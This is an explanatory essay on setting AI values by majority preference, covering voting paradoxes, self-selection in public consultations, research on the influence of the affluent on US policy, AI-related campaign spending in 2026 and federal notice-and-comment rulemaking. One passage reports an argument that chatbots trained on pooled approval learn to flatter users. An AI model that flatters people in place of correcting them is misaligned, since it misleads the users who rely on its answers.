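# Setting AI values by majority preference: loud and well-resourced voices, and the slowness of democratic input

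## What it means to set AI values by majority preference, and the two objections

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have to decide how their systems should behave where people's values differ, and state that decision in a form they can use in training. This is called value specification. One proposal is to ask people and adopt what most of them prefer. Majoritarian aggregation is any method that combines many people's preferences into one result by favouring what most of the counted answers support, such as a referendum or a survey in which the most popular option wins.

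Two objections to the proposal come from experience with democratic government. People who speak up and people with money get more than their share of influence, and collecting public input takes so long that decisions come late.

When a user asks for a one-sided essay on abortion, a chatbot could write it as asked, add the opposing case, or decline, and companies have had to choose among these responses. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) says that ChatGPT should have no political bias in any direction and should be objective by default, with the user in control. The rules in OpenAI's February 2025 guidelines, as listed in thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, include one that tells the model to present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum and another that forbids it to help with targeted manipulation of political views. An essay for a debating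 class clearly falls under the first rule. The same essay rewritten for a chosen group of wavering voters probably falls under the second, so someone has to decide where to draw the line between them.

Anthropic asks its chatbot Claude for what *Claude's Constitution* describes as professional reticence. Claude may discuss the arguments about abortion, for example, but by default keeps any opinion to itself. The company also tests whether Claude treats opposing political sides equally by sending it the same request from each side and comparing the answers. AiNews counts 1,350 such pairs, including requests for persuasive essays. Fortune (2025) reported even-handedness scores of 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 66% for Meta's Llama 4. These scores measure how closely each model met a standard that Anthropic chose. They can't show that the standard is right to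 someone who thinks chatbots should stay out of partisan argument altogether.

### How a decision reaches the system

Developers have two main ways of getting such a decision into a chatbot. In the more common one, people look at two responses to the same request and pick the better one. The developer uses many thousands of these pairwise comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that scores responses to match people's picks, and then trains the chatbot to produce responses that score highly. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, point out that this method assumes all the comparisons reflect one true scale of quality and treats differences between people as noise. When people from different backgrounds disagree, the training still combines their preferences, using a rule that nobody chose openly.

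The other way starts from a written specification of intended behaviour, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution. A developer can give a model the principles in such a document, have it criticise and revise responses according to them, and have it choose the better of two responses in place of a human judge. The developer then trains a reward model on those choices, so both ways can involve a reward model.

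Neither writing a constitution nor having people compare pairs of responses settles whose values to use. Steingrüber and Baum (2025) stress this point in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* because, they say, the alignment literature often misses it. A company can fill a constitution with the views of philosophers or the results of a public vote, and it can hire experts or ordinary citizens to compare responses. Whether pairwise comparison is democratic depends on who takes part and what the developer does with their answers, even though the large number of participants makes it look democratic.

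AI developers' own staff currently do most of the work of specifying AI values. At Anthropic, Amanda Askell wrote most of the constitution, and Joe Carlsmith wrote significant parts of many sections. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a process that involves more people, in which any employee may propose changes and dozens have contributed text. The company also gathers public feedback and credits it with many changes, but an internal group drawn from several departments approves the final version.

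### Why people propose asking the public

OpenAI concedes that models often work where there is "no one morally correct answer upon which everyone can agree", and the argument for public input begins roughly there. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, develops the argument using the political philosopher John Rawls's idea that reasonable people hold contrasting beliefs about how to live, and that evidence and argument will not bring them all to one view. Even a developer that had found the true morality could not convince everyone else, so building that morality into a powerful technology would impose it on people who reject it, and could end in domination. Gabriel therefore looks for a fair way to choose principles when people disagree.

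Gabriel sees several advantages in voting. More people end up living under rules they have endorsed, each person's vote weighs the same, and, most importantly, a vote can confer legitimacy. Even a fully justified principle may have no authority over people who never agreed to it, and their active endorsement gives it that authority. Gabriel limits this point to systems that operate at national or international scale. Besides voting, he considers human rights that many cultures already accept and principles that people would choose if they did not know their own place in society.

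Developers also have less lofty motives. In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum (2024) notes that some may be reluctant to impose their values on others, while some may simply prefer to leave ethics to society. (This is Seth Baum, not the Kevin Baum who wrote with Steingrüber.) A third reason is the hope that consulting many people will produce better answers.

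That hope needs more support than it usually gets. The standard argument for it is Condorcet's jury theorem, under which a majority becomes almost certain to choose correctly as the number of voters grows. Steingrüber and Baum observe that the theorem requires voters who judge independently and are each more likely to be right than wrong. It also requires a correct answer, which is a problem for people who turned to voting because they doubted there was one.

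The legitimacy argument is stronger, but it too is conditional, because it depends on whether an AI system's values coerce anyone. Steingrüber and Baum ask when they do. An assistant that refuses to buy meat coerces a shopper if everybody has to shop through it, but not if another assistant will place the order or the shopper can easily go to the butcher. So the case for a public say grows with the system's market power, and a supply of differently aligned systems could achieve some of what proponents expect from a vote.

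Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, reject the aim altogether. They argue that people reward agreement over correction, so a system trained on pooled approval learns to flatter, and that even coherent and locally legitimate preferences often damage the societies that hold them. They would train for competence within minimum standards of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and let values differ only where those standards are met. The evidence on flattery is a real problem for measuring preferences by approval of single responses, but it is a weaker objection to asking people, outside any particular conversation, what rules a chatbot should follow. Kazeev and Phan also defend their minimum standards as what people want when they reflect, which is itself a claim about public preference.

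### Three choices that come before any count

Before anyone can find out what most people prefer, they must settle three things, which Baum calls standing, measurement and aggregation. Standing is who counts. For the partisan essay, it could be the chatbot's users, the citizens of one country, or everyone whom political persuasion might affect. Measurement is how to record each person's values, whether by surveying people, watching what they do, or estimating what they would think after reflection. Aggregation is how to combine those records into one result.

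The third choice matters little when there are only two options, but with three, "what most people prefer" can lose its meaning. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which 23 voters rank three options. The version below keeps their numbers but uses the chatbot's possible answers to the essay request as the options.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Write as asked | Add opposing case | Decline |
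| 4 | Write as asked | Decline | Add opposing case |
| 9 | Add opposing case | Decline | Write as asked |
| 4 | Decline | Write as asked | Add opposing case |
| 2 | Decline | Add opposing case | Write as asked |

The same ballots produce a different winner under each of three counting rules. Under instant runoff, the option with the fewest first places drops out and its voters' next choices count instead. "Decline" drops out first, with six, and "write as asked" then beats "add opposing case" by 12 to 11. A Borda count gives two points for a first place and one for a second, and "decline" wins with 25 points, against 24 for "add opposing case" and 20 for "write as asked". Comparing the options two at a time produces a circle: "write as asked" beats "add opposing case" by 12 to 11, "add opposing case" beats "decline" by 13 to 10, and "decline" beats "write as asked" by 15 to 8. The ranked-pairs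 rule breaks the circle by discarding the narrowest of these victories, so "add opposing case" wins.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in the 1950s that no voting rule removes the difficulty. Suppose a rule must turn any set of individual rankings into a consistent collective ranking, respect unanimous preferences, and rank any two options only by how people rank those two. With three or more options, the only rules that meet these conditions copy a single person's ranking.

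Baum argues that letting the public choose the rule as well would be circular, because the public's view depends on whose views count, how they are measured and how they are combined. A vote on who may vote, for example, already needs a list of voters. Steingrüber and Baum find the same problem in the values behind a fair procedure. They argue that "free and equal" voting is a moral standard that some of the people affected could reasonably reject, and that if the procedure is unjustified, so is its result. In practice somebody decides these questions, as the drafters of a country's constitution do. This does not rule out the proposal, since every democracy began with choices that no vote had authorised. But a developer that adopts the majority's view has already made value judgments of its own and should be ready to defend them.

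People can also make those judgments in bad faith. Baum sorts this manipulation by which of the three choices it affects and by when it happens. Manipulation of design happens while someone is setting the rules, and manipulation of implementation happens later, when people take part under those rules.

| | Design | Implementation |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | Give standing only to allies | Kill rivals |
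| Measurement | Ask loaded questions | Forcibly assimilate rivals |
| Aggregation | Gerrymander | None listed |

Milder versions are more relevant to a consultation about chatbots. Baum's examples for standing include telling opponents the wrong polling day, refusing employees time off to vote, and running advertisements that discourage the other side from turning out. His examples for measurement include propaganda and disinformation, which favour whoever has the most money or political control over whoever has the better argument. Outsiders can also tamper with design, by hacking the system or influencing the people who build it.

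Baum defines manipulation broadly, as anything that shifts society's combined values in the direction the actor wants, so teaching ethics counts as well as rigging a ballot. He accepts that some manipulation is good. The hardest abuse to detect may be when a designer works out which of several ethically defensible rules for whose values count or how to combine them will produce the outcome they prefer, then recommends that rule as a matter of principle. Baum's taxonomy lists what could happen, with examples from elections, but does not show how large the effects are. When he wrote, few AI systems that aggregated values existed outside research.

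### The first objection: loud and well-resourced voices

Under majority rule one head counts for as much as another. A billionaire and an activist with free evenings each have one vote, so if they get more than their share of influence, they must get it before the count or after it. There are four places where this can happen:

- who answers;
- what the organiser asks, including which options appear at all (agenda setting);
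- what people have come to believe by the time they answer;
- who applies the result.

Baum's table covers the first three. It omits the last because he writes about the combined values, not what a company does with them. A company can run a well-designed survey and then interpret the results, shelve them or adopt only the convenient ones. There is a long-running dispute over how far elected governments in the United States follow affluent citizens rather than average ones.

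Loud voices have most of their effect at the first of these points. In a population of 1,000, for example, 100 people might hold some view X strongly while the other 900 mildly oppose it. An organiser invites everyone to comment, and 60% of the first group and 5% of the second respond, giving 60 responses for X and 45 against. A tenth of the population has produced 57% of the responses, so even an honest count shows a majority for X.

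This is called self-selection. People decide whether to take part, so those who care more, or have more time and money, are over-represented. If a share *p* of the population holds the view and responds at rate *r*, while everyone else responds at rate *q*, supporters make up *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*q*) of the answers. They become an apparent majority once *r*/*q* exceeds (1 − *p*)/*p*. A group of 10% must respond at more than nine times the rate of the rest, and in the example it responds at twelve times. A group of 40% must respond at just over 1.5 times the rate of the rest. Self-selection is thus most likely to reverse the result on closely divided questions, which are also the ones people most want to vote on.

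A larger consultation does not help, because if the organiser invites a million people with the same response rates, 57% of the answers will still favour X. Weighting the answers by age, sex or region may not help either, since the keen may out-respond the indifferent within every group. The better remedy is a representative sample, in which the organiser chooses participants who together match the population on stated traits. Conitzer and colleagues recommend this when a developer cannot ask everyone affected, and point to existing methods for choosing citizens' assemblies. But selection only determines who is invited. If the organiser picks 100 people at random and they respond at the same rates as before, the expected answers are 6 to 4.5 in favour of X, and the bias returns. The organiser also has to pay people, follow up with them and make taking part easy, until the indifferent answer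 about as often as the keen.

Even a perfect sample addresses only one of the four points at which money can influence the result. It largely removes the advantage a group gains by paying for organisers and reminders to raise its response rate. A wealthy sponsor can still frame the question, advertise for a year beforehand, or own the company that implements the answer.

### The opposite fault: a majority that overrides

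Some people would say that the 100 deserved to win because they care a great deal and the 900 hardly at all. Baum lists counting preferences by intensity, or how strongly people hold them, alongside "one person, one vote" as a defensible principle. An open consultation in effect applies a crude version of this principle. If 60% of the small group and 5% of the large group respond, each member of the small group gets twelve times the weight of each member of the large one. Nobody chose that ratio, and it reflects spare time and money as well as conviction. Baum makes a similar point about markets, where the rich may pay a lot for things that matter little to them.

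Now suppose the organiser corrects everything and the count comes out at 900 to 100 against X. If the majority then has the chatbot refuse all help with arguments for X, 900 people satisfy a mild dislike while 100 lose something important to them. Neither cheating nor loud voices distorted this result. The fault lies in letting a true majority settle a matter that perhaps should not have been put to a vote. Gabriel describes rights as claims by individuals that resist being added up in this way, and he argues that technology may need constraints against oppressive practices, even widely supported ones. He adds that past societies accepted serious injustices as normal and that ours may be doing the same.

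Critics of majority rule often treat these two complaints as one, although one is that a minority has too much influence and the other is that it has too little. Remedies for one can make the other worse. A representative sample with equal votes stops the 100 from posing as a majority, but it also removes the only way their strength of feeling affected the result. Giving them extra weight or a veto because they feel strongly gives every organised interest a reason to claim strong feelings. Fixed rights avoid that trade-off by excluding some questions from the vote, but they bring back the earlier problem of who draws up the list of rights.

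### The second objection: slowness

The other objection is that democratic input is slow. Input lag is the time between collecting people's views and those views taking effect, which for a chatbot means a change in how the public version behaves. In between, someone has to combine the answers, decide what they imply, revise the written specification, and train and release a model. If this takes a long time, people's opinions or the questions that need answering may change. OpenAI has had to add rules for autonomous agents and for users under 18 as its products changed, and a survey about chat responses would give it little guidance on either. Meanwhile, the system keeps answering requests, so the developer's own choice applies by default.

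The objection that public input is slow combines two claims. One is that the whole process takes too long, and the other is that consulting the public causes the delay. The second claim needs evidence, since the organisation may spend most of the time on its own deliberations or on training. OpenAI usually writes the Model Spec to describe behaviour zero to three months ahead of the present, and it acknowledges that training may lag behind updates to the text. A specification revised to match public opinion can therefore be published before any model follows it. Some changes need no training. Fortune reports that Anthropic rewrote Claude's system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, to discourage unsolicited political opinions, and a developer can edit such instructions far faster than it can retrain a model.

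Gathering input quickly also makes the first objection more serious. An open web form can collect thousands of answers in a few days, from whoever chooses to respond. Recruiting a representative sample and persuading its less interested members to reply takes longer, so a developer in a hurry will be drawn to the web form, which gives a determined tenth of the population its 57%.

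## Whose preferences United States policy follows

Much of the dispute over whether affluent Americans have more say than others in federal policy concerns one dataset. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Gilens and Page used it to compare what different groups wanted on 1,779 proposed policy changes with what the government then did. They concluded that affluent citizens and organised business groups have substantial influence, while average citizens have little or no independent influence. An AI developer that consults the public is in much the same position as that government, because it hears what people prefer and then makes the decision itself.

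### How Gilens and Page measured influence

The proposals come from national surveys conducted between 1981 and 2002. Each question asked whether people favoured or opposed a specific change that the federal government could make. Gilens and Page left out constitutional amendments, matters for the Supreme Court and proposals with an unclear outcome. Research assistants then searched news reports, government data and academic papers to find out whether each change happened within four years of the survey. The set leans towards prominent issues because pollsters chose the questions. It includes few narrow matters, such as a tax break for one firm, on which interest groups may get their way even more often.

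The surveys used different income brackets. To make their results comparable, the researchers fitted a curve relating income to support on each question (a quadratic logistic regression) and used it to estimate support at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of income. The 50th percentile stands for the average citizen and the 90th for economic elites, although a household at the 90th percentile received only about $146,000 in 2012.

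The researchers drew their interest groups from *Fortune* magazine's "Power 25" lists of influential lobbies and added ten industries that spent heavily on lobbying. They recorded whether each group strongly or somewhat favoured or opposed each proposal. The alignment score is ln(*F* + 1) − ln(*O* + 1), where *F* is the number of groups strongly in favour plus half the number somewhat in favour, and *O* is the same sum for opponents. The logarithms make each additional group count for less, so the first strong supporter adds 0.69 to the score and the eleventh adds 0.09.

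A regression then estimated how adoption varies with each group's position, holding the others fixed. All the predictors run from 0 to 1.

| Whose position | Coefficient on its own | Coefficient with citizens, affluent and all groups together | Coefficient with interest groups split in two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Affluent citizens | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| All interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 | |
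| Business groups | | | 0.43 |
| Mass-based groups | | | 0.24 |

Average citizens' support for a policy predicts its adoption quite well when it is the only predictor in the model. When the model also includes support from affluent citizens and interest groups, the coefficient for average citizens falls to 0.03, with a standard error of 0.08, and is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The coefficients imply that a policy change's chance of adoption rises from 18% to 45% if support among the affluent rises from one in five to four in five and everyone else stays neutral. The chance rises from 16% to 47% if five interest groups are strongly in favour rather than strongly against. It stays at around 30% whether hardly any average citizens want the change or nearly all do.

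Business groups have a larger coefficient mostly because more of them take part. A typical issue involves about twice as many business groups as mass-based groups, such as unions and membership organisations, but individual groups of each kind have about equal influence. Keen respondents have a similar advantage in an open consultation, where they can gain influence just by taking part more often.

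Together, these predictors explain only about 7% of the variation in outcomes. Gilens and Page suggest that their rough measures of elites and interest groups may partly explain this, but they accept that other causes may matter too. One is a strong bias towards leaving things as they are. When a narrow majority of the public wanted a change, it happened about 30% of the time, and when 80% wanted it, about 43% of the time. The separation of powers, the two chambers of Congress and the chambers' rules all give opponents ways to block a proposal. CPS Blog reports that Page considers this especially serious when many people think that policy has to change. It is also relevant to the complaint that democracy is slow, because the delay here comes after the public has given its opinion.

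### How people can get their way without influence

Average citizens can often get the policies they want even when the coefficient for their influence is only 0.03. Suppose a government considers 100 proposals, affluent and middle-income people agree on 90 of them, and the government always does what the affluent want. Middle-income people then get their way 90 times because they agree with the affluent. But to estimate their influence, the regression in effect compares proposals that have the same level of support among the affluent but different levels among middle-income people. This government treats such proposals alike, so the coefficient for middle-income people is zero.

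Average and affluent Americans tend to support the same policies. Across the 1,779 proposals, the correlation between their levels of support is 0.78 after correcting for measurement error, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Gilens and Page therefore accept that average citizens often get the policies they favour. But they call this "democracy by coincidence" because it fails people whenever they disagree with the affluent, which happens on parts of tax policy, trade, corporate regulation and abortion. They also accept that elites may have helped to produce the agreement by shaping what everyone else believes.

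A developer's public consultation could leave the same doubt about whether the public had any influence. If a survey found that 80% of users approved of a chatbot's rules on political essays, it would show only that most users agreed with the company. To show that users had influence, the company would need to identify rules it changed because they disagreed.

Conversely, if the government always followed middle-income people, the affluent would still get their way on the 90 proposals where the two groups agree, despite having no influence. Only the ten disputed proposals can show which group the government follows, so any estimate of each group's influence depends heavily on a small part of the evidence.

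### The dispute over the estimate

Bashir (2015), in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, criticizes this causal step. He points out that the case against majority rule depends entirely on it, since Gilens and Page do not claim that outcomes match the wishes of the wealthy disproportionately often. He thinks the regression tends to underestimate the influence of middle-income people.

Enns (2015) argues in *Reconsidering the Middle* that coincidental representation, in which one group gets what it wants because another group wants it too, happens even where the two groups' levels of support differ. Suppose 72% of middle-income people want more school funding and 52% want a higher minimum wage, while among the affluent the figures are 60% and 40%. The groups are 12 points apart on both policies, yet a politician who could pass only one would choose school funding whichever group he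 followed. In the actual data, support in the two groups differs by 10 points or less on 82% of the questions. On the other 18%, the correlation between the groups' support is still 0.68, so Enns expects that policy would look much the same if it followed the middle and ignored the affluent.

Gilens, in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*, replied that the affluent were twice as likely to see the policies they strongly favoured adopted. Enns answered that this comparison uses 5.1% of the data. Giving the middle the same success rate on those proposals would have changed about 20 outcomes between 1981 and 2004, or 1.1% of all the proposals. How much those changes would have mattered depends on which policies they involved. A different outcome on a major tax law could affect people for decades, but a count of policies weights it the same as a minor measure.

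A simpler approach is to count who wins when the groups disagree. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien did this for about 1,800 proposals in *When do the Rich Win?* (2017). They found that the rich and the middle class agreed on roughly 90% of the proposals and that the rich won 53% of the disagreements, which is about 95 wins for the rich and 85 for the middle class. The policies that the rich won did not lean consistently conservative or liberal.

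However, a count of wins can understate a difference in influence, because whoever opposes a change usually wins. Suppose the rich and the middle disagree on 200 proposed changes, and each group favours half of them. If the government adopts 40% of the changes that only the rich favour and 20% of those that only the middle favours, the rich get 40 changes and block 80. Their win rate is only 60%, even though their proposals succeed twice as often. Still, with the same even split, a win rate of 53% would mean a gap of only six percentage points in adoption, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the middle has no influence.

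The most thorough re-analysis, also by Enns, is *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* (2026). It examines Gilens's practice, in earlier work, of keeping only the proposals where two income groups' support differs by more than 10 points. The affluent like one set of these proposals more than the poor do, and the other set less. Within each set, proposals with more support from the poor are more likely to be adopted. But the proposals that the affluent like more are adopted more often overall, and they also tend to have less support from the poor. Pooling the two sets therefore makes the relationship disappear, an instance of Simpson's paradox.

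When Enns allows for the different rates of adoption, the coefficient for people at the 10th percentile rises from 0.02 to 0.33, while that for the affluent falls from 0.46 to 0.31. When he simulated a government that gave both groups equal influence, the original method wrongly showed no influence for the poor and three times the true influence for the affluent. Applied to other groups in the same data, the method implies that federal policy ignored women, Democrats and independents for two decades.

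Enns does not claim that the poor have as much influence as the affluent. When he simulated a government that followed only the affluent, his corrected analysis still indicated that the poor had influence, because the two groups' preferences are so similar. The data therefore cannot show whether the two groups have equal influence.

Enns's objection to the 2014 regression is different because that regression used all 1,779 proposals. Both income groups answered the same survey questions, so slanted wording could push their answers in the same direction and make them look more alike than they are. Gilens and Page corrected for this kind of error. Before the correction, the correlation between middle-income and affluent support is 0.94. Enns finds that the results depend on how much shared error the researchers assume, and he thinks Gilens and Page's estimate of that error is almost certainly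 too high.

When he treats the public as a single group, its support for a policy predicts adoption even after he accounts for interest groups. The coefficients are 3.11 for the public, 2.37 for business groups and 1.11 for mass-based groups, and the difference between the public and business groups is not statistically significant. These coefficients are on a different scale from those in the table above. This is reasonable evidence that public opinion has some connection with policy, but it doesn't show whether officials were listening to the whole public or only to its richer members.

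Research with other data is also divided. In *The Party or the Purse?*, Lax, Phillips and Zelizer (2019) studied 49 Senate votes between 2001 and 2015 and concluded that earlier work had overstated the influence of the affluent. They argue that scholars have paid too little attention to partisan bias in whose opinions senators follow. Schakel found large advantages for the affluent in the Netherlands, as did Mathisen in Norway, but Enns notes that both restricted their data to preference gaps and so may have the same flaw. He also cites comparative research, by Elkjær and Iversen among others, in which policy is sometimes closer to what middle-income people want.

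Very little of this evidence concerns billionaires. Gilens and Page use the 90th percentile as a stand-in for the truly wealthy, partly because, on 13 questions in a 2011 survey, the top 2% of earners agreed more closely with the top 10% than with the average respondent. Enns rejects this substitution. In 2022, a family at the 90th percentile had an income of just over $155,000, which two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California, could earn together. In later work, Gilens and Page suspected that much of the influence they had detected belonged to multimillionaires and billionaires, but they had no data to test this.

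### The routes from money to policy

Gilens and Page measured whose preferences correlated with whether 1,779 policy proposals were adopted, and they say their data can do little to distinguish between possible mechanisms of influence. Other research has examined lobbying, campaign money, turnout and the background of officials, with mixed results.

The most direct evidence is on lobbying. A team led by Frank Baumgartner followed 98 issues in Congress and found that outcomes tended modestly to favour the side with more resources, including lobbying budgets, campaign contributions and members. The regression results for interest groups are consistent with this, and much of the groups' work consists of blocking change. Where at least one group took a position, most of the groups involved opposed the change in 55% of cases and favoured it in 36%. This research does not cover companies' lobbying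 of the agencies that write federal rules or of the European Union's institutions in Brussels.

A high success rate is weaker evidence of influence. Mark Smith examined 2,364 issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce, the largest business lobby, had taken a public position. The Chamber seems to have got its way fairly often, but Gilens and Page observe that this would show influence only if the Chamber chose its positions without regard to its chances of winning.

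Campaign money raises the same difficulty, since donors often give to candidates who would win anyway or who already agree with them. The economist Fred McChesney argued that the pressure can also come from politicians, who extract contributions by threatening to harm donors' interests. But wealthy donors can now spend far more than before. In 2010 the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision opened the way for super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with a candidate's campaign. Super PACs accounted for 3% of federal election giving in the 2009–2010 cycle and 23% in the 2017–2018 cycle.

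The affluent also vote, volunteer and donate more than poorer citizens. Enns adds that rules on voter identification and on people with felony convictions can widen the turnout gap. But unequal turnout distorts policy only if voters and non-voters want different things, and according to research that Gilens and Page cite, the differences are generally small. Turnout alone is therefore unlikely to explain a large advantage for the affluent. If such an advantage exists, it is also unclear why people in the middle and below, who make up a majority, do not use their votes to remove unresponsive politicians.

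The class background of officials is the hardest route to assess from this literature. Officials whose lives resemble those of the affluent may share their views without any lobbying. Philip Burch documented the economic backgrounds of federal officials throughout American history, but to measure the effect of background, a researcher would also have to compare how officials of different origins decide when their parties and constituents are alike.

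### AI money in the 2026 midterm elections

Wealthy donors on both sides of the dispute over AI regulation have recently spent heavily on political campaigns. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it would support candidates who favour a single national framework for AI instead of differing state laws (Leading the Future, 2025). Public First, founded by the former members of Congress Brad Carson and Chris Stewart, supports candidates who want stricter rules. Its funders include Anthropic and the company's co-founder Dario Amodei. Gold (2025) reported in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* that Meta had also set up a super PAC, partly to counter state regulation.

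After the vote on 3 November 2026, NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gave these totals, of which Public First supplied its own:

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Congressional candidates backed | 17 | 48 |
| Candidates who won | 10 | 41, with two races undecided |

Leading the Future has a much better record by this count, but the comparison has the same flaw as the Chamber of Commerce's success rate. Many of its candidates were running in safe seats, and many had little record on AI. Some of its biggest bets failed, including its support for Darline Graham, a Republican senator who lost in South Carolina, a heavily Republican state. Reports differ on how much it spent on her. NDTV Profit reports more than $4.1 million from the network, while UA.News, citing a TechCrunch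 count, reports $4.8 million, which includes spending by a second committee called Building the Future.

The two networks opposed each other most directly in a Democratic primary in New York in June, when Alex Bores, the architect of the state's AI law, was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million in his favour, but he lost. Nobody can tell from one contest whether he would have won if neither had spent anything. Public First also helped Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote AI laws in California and Colorado, and both won House seats.

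Other donors spent far more and also lost major races. Elon Musk spent more than $445 million, including $205 million on a failed attempt to win the Senate race in Texas, according to federal filings cited in The Straits Times' *US midterms*. The cryptocurrency industry spent $166 million, including $64 million on trying to defeat Sherrod Brown in Ohio, who won. But 2026 was a very bad year for Republicans, with voters angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran. The defeats of Graham and two other Republicans whom Leading the Future backed in close races, in Montana and North Carolina, are therefore weak evidence about whether campaign spending works under ordinary conditions.

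Election results may also be a poor measure of the network's effect. Gold reported that its first advertisement in Texas promoted a Republican candidate without directly mentioning AI, so the voters it persuaded were not expressing a view on regulation. A legislator who sees what happened to Bores may avoid the subject even if no one spends any money. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the industry, accused Leading the Future of trying to intimidate lawmakers in this way, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Testing that claim would require evidence of bills that members of Congress decided not to introduce, and the members elected in November do not take their seats until January 2027.

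The public has a fairly clear general preference for regulating AI. In a Gallup poll from September 2025, 80% of American adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. In an NBC exit poll on election day, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. If the new Congress passes stricter rules, it will be doing both what most people want and what Public First's donors paid to promote, so no one will be able to tell from the law alone which of them Congress followed.

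## Public comment on United States federal rules

Congress leaves much of the detail of federal law to agencies. *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012) cites an estimate that agency officials write more than 90% of modern American laws. Their rules determine, for example, which foods a company may market as organic and which species have legal protection. Unlike Congress, an agency usually has to publish a draft, invite public comment, and explain its response. Researchers can compare the draft with the final rule and see who asked for the changes, which makes influence easier to trace than in Gilens and Page's data on income and policy.

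### From proposal to court

The procedure, known as notice and comment, comes from the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. An agency publishes its proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. Anyone may then send written comments, usually for 30 to 60 days. Staff read the comments, decide whether to revise the text, and publish a final rule with a preamble explaining it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, notes in *Federal Rulemaking* (2012) that agencies may skip the proposal in certain circumstances.

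An agency must respond to every material comment, meaning one that could affect whether the rule is sound. It may answer similar comments together and ignore irrelevant ones. When the Federal Highway Administration proposed to recommend, rather than allow, fluorescent yellow-green backgrounds on pedestrian warning signs, many people objected, and the agency discussed their objections when it published the final rule.

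People whom a final rule harms can generally challenge it in court. Judges may strike it down if they find it "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion", or otherwise unlawful. Since the early 1970s, many judges have applied hard look review, which requires the agency to explain its decision in detail, justify any departure from past decisions and consider alternatives. AI companies face no equivalent check. OpenAI collects feedback on its Model Spec, but if it ignores a good objection, nobody can ask a court to send the document back.

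Almost anyone may take part in notice and comment, but officials weigh the arguments and need not follow the more numerous side. A single comment that exposes an error in a cost estimate can therefore matter more than 100,000 postcards saying only yes or no. If the agency ignores the error, it may lose in court, whereas it can answer all the postcards in a sentence. Weighing arguments weakens the advantage that a keen minority has in an open poll, but it gives a different advantage to anyone who can pay lawyers, economists and engineers to write comments.

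### Ten firms against a million people

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups with large stakes organise more easily than large groups with small ones. Suppose a proposed rule would cost each of a million people $10 and earn each of ten firms $1 million, so that the total is $10 million on each side. Someone whose time is worth $20 an hour would give up $20 to save $10 by spending an hour on a comment, even if that comment were certain to defeat the rule. A firm could spend $100,000 on a detailed submission and expect to profit if this raised the rule's chance of adoption by more than ten percentage points. If the ten firms split the bill equally, each would expect to profit from an increase of more than one point.

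The million people could also share the cost of a $1 million campaign by giving a dollar each. But each benefits from the rule's defeat whether or not they contribute, and one missing dollar makes no difference, so everyone has a reason to leave it to the others. The firms face the same temptation, but because there are only ten of them, each has a tenth of the gain at stake and can easily see who has not paid.

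A rule can be clearly harmful overall without changing these incentives much. If it cost each person $19, the public would lose $19 million and the firms would gain $10 million, but the hour it takes to write a comment would still be worth more to each person than the $19 the comment could save them.

Olson's argument does not easily explain why millions of people comment on federal rules anyway. Some care about more than the money at stake. Advocacy groups also make commenting easy by writing a text that supporters can sign in a minute. The political scientist Devin Judge-Lord collected millions of comments on federal rules and found that most came from such organised campaigns. But an agency can easily give a brief answer to a form letter, even one with many signatures. The organisers still have to pay for research if they want to match the firms' submission.

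### Whose comments change rules

Yackee and Yackee (2006) tested for this advantage in *A Bias Towards Business?*, using almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 rules from 1994 to 2001. They found that businesses had an important influence on the content of final rules and that other commenters did not. Business influence also grew as businesses made up a larger share of the commenters, even though agencies do not count comments as votes.

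This may happen because officials give way to powerful businesses, or because businesses supply more of the technical information that an agency has to answer. The second explanation is less troubling because the information, if accurate, improves the rule, but it still leaves people who cannot afford the research with little influence. As with the Chamber of Commerce's lobbying record, some businesses may also have asked for changes that officials were already inclined to make.

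In *Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations* (2006), Susan Yackee examined 40 rules and 1,444 comments from interest groups and found that attention from Congress constrained the groups' influence, while attention from the president did not. Maraam Dwidar, who discussed her research with the Niskanen Center, found that agencies respond especially to coalitions of different kinds of organisation. A public interest group with little money may therefore gain more influence by finding unlikely allies than by collecting more signatures.

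Besides commenting on a rule, groups can lobby the White House's Office of Management and Budget, which reviews many important drafts. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, studied more than 1,500 rules that went through this review. Rules were more likely to change when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did. In *Federal Rulemaking* (2009), GAO examined 12 reviewed rules and found that ten had changed, about half of them in the text of the regulation. Agencies' records did not always show where a change had come from, so a commenter might never learn who had persuaded the government to do something else.

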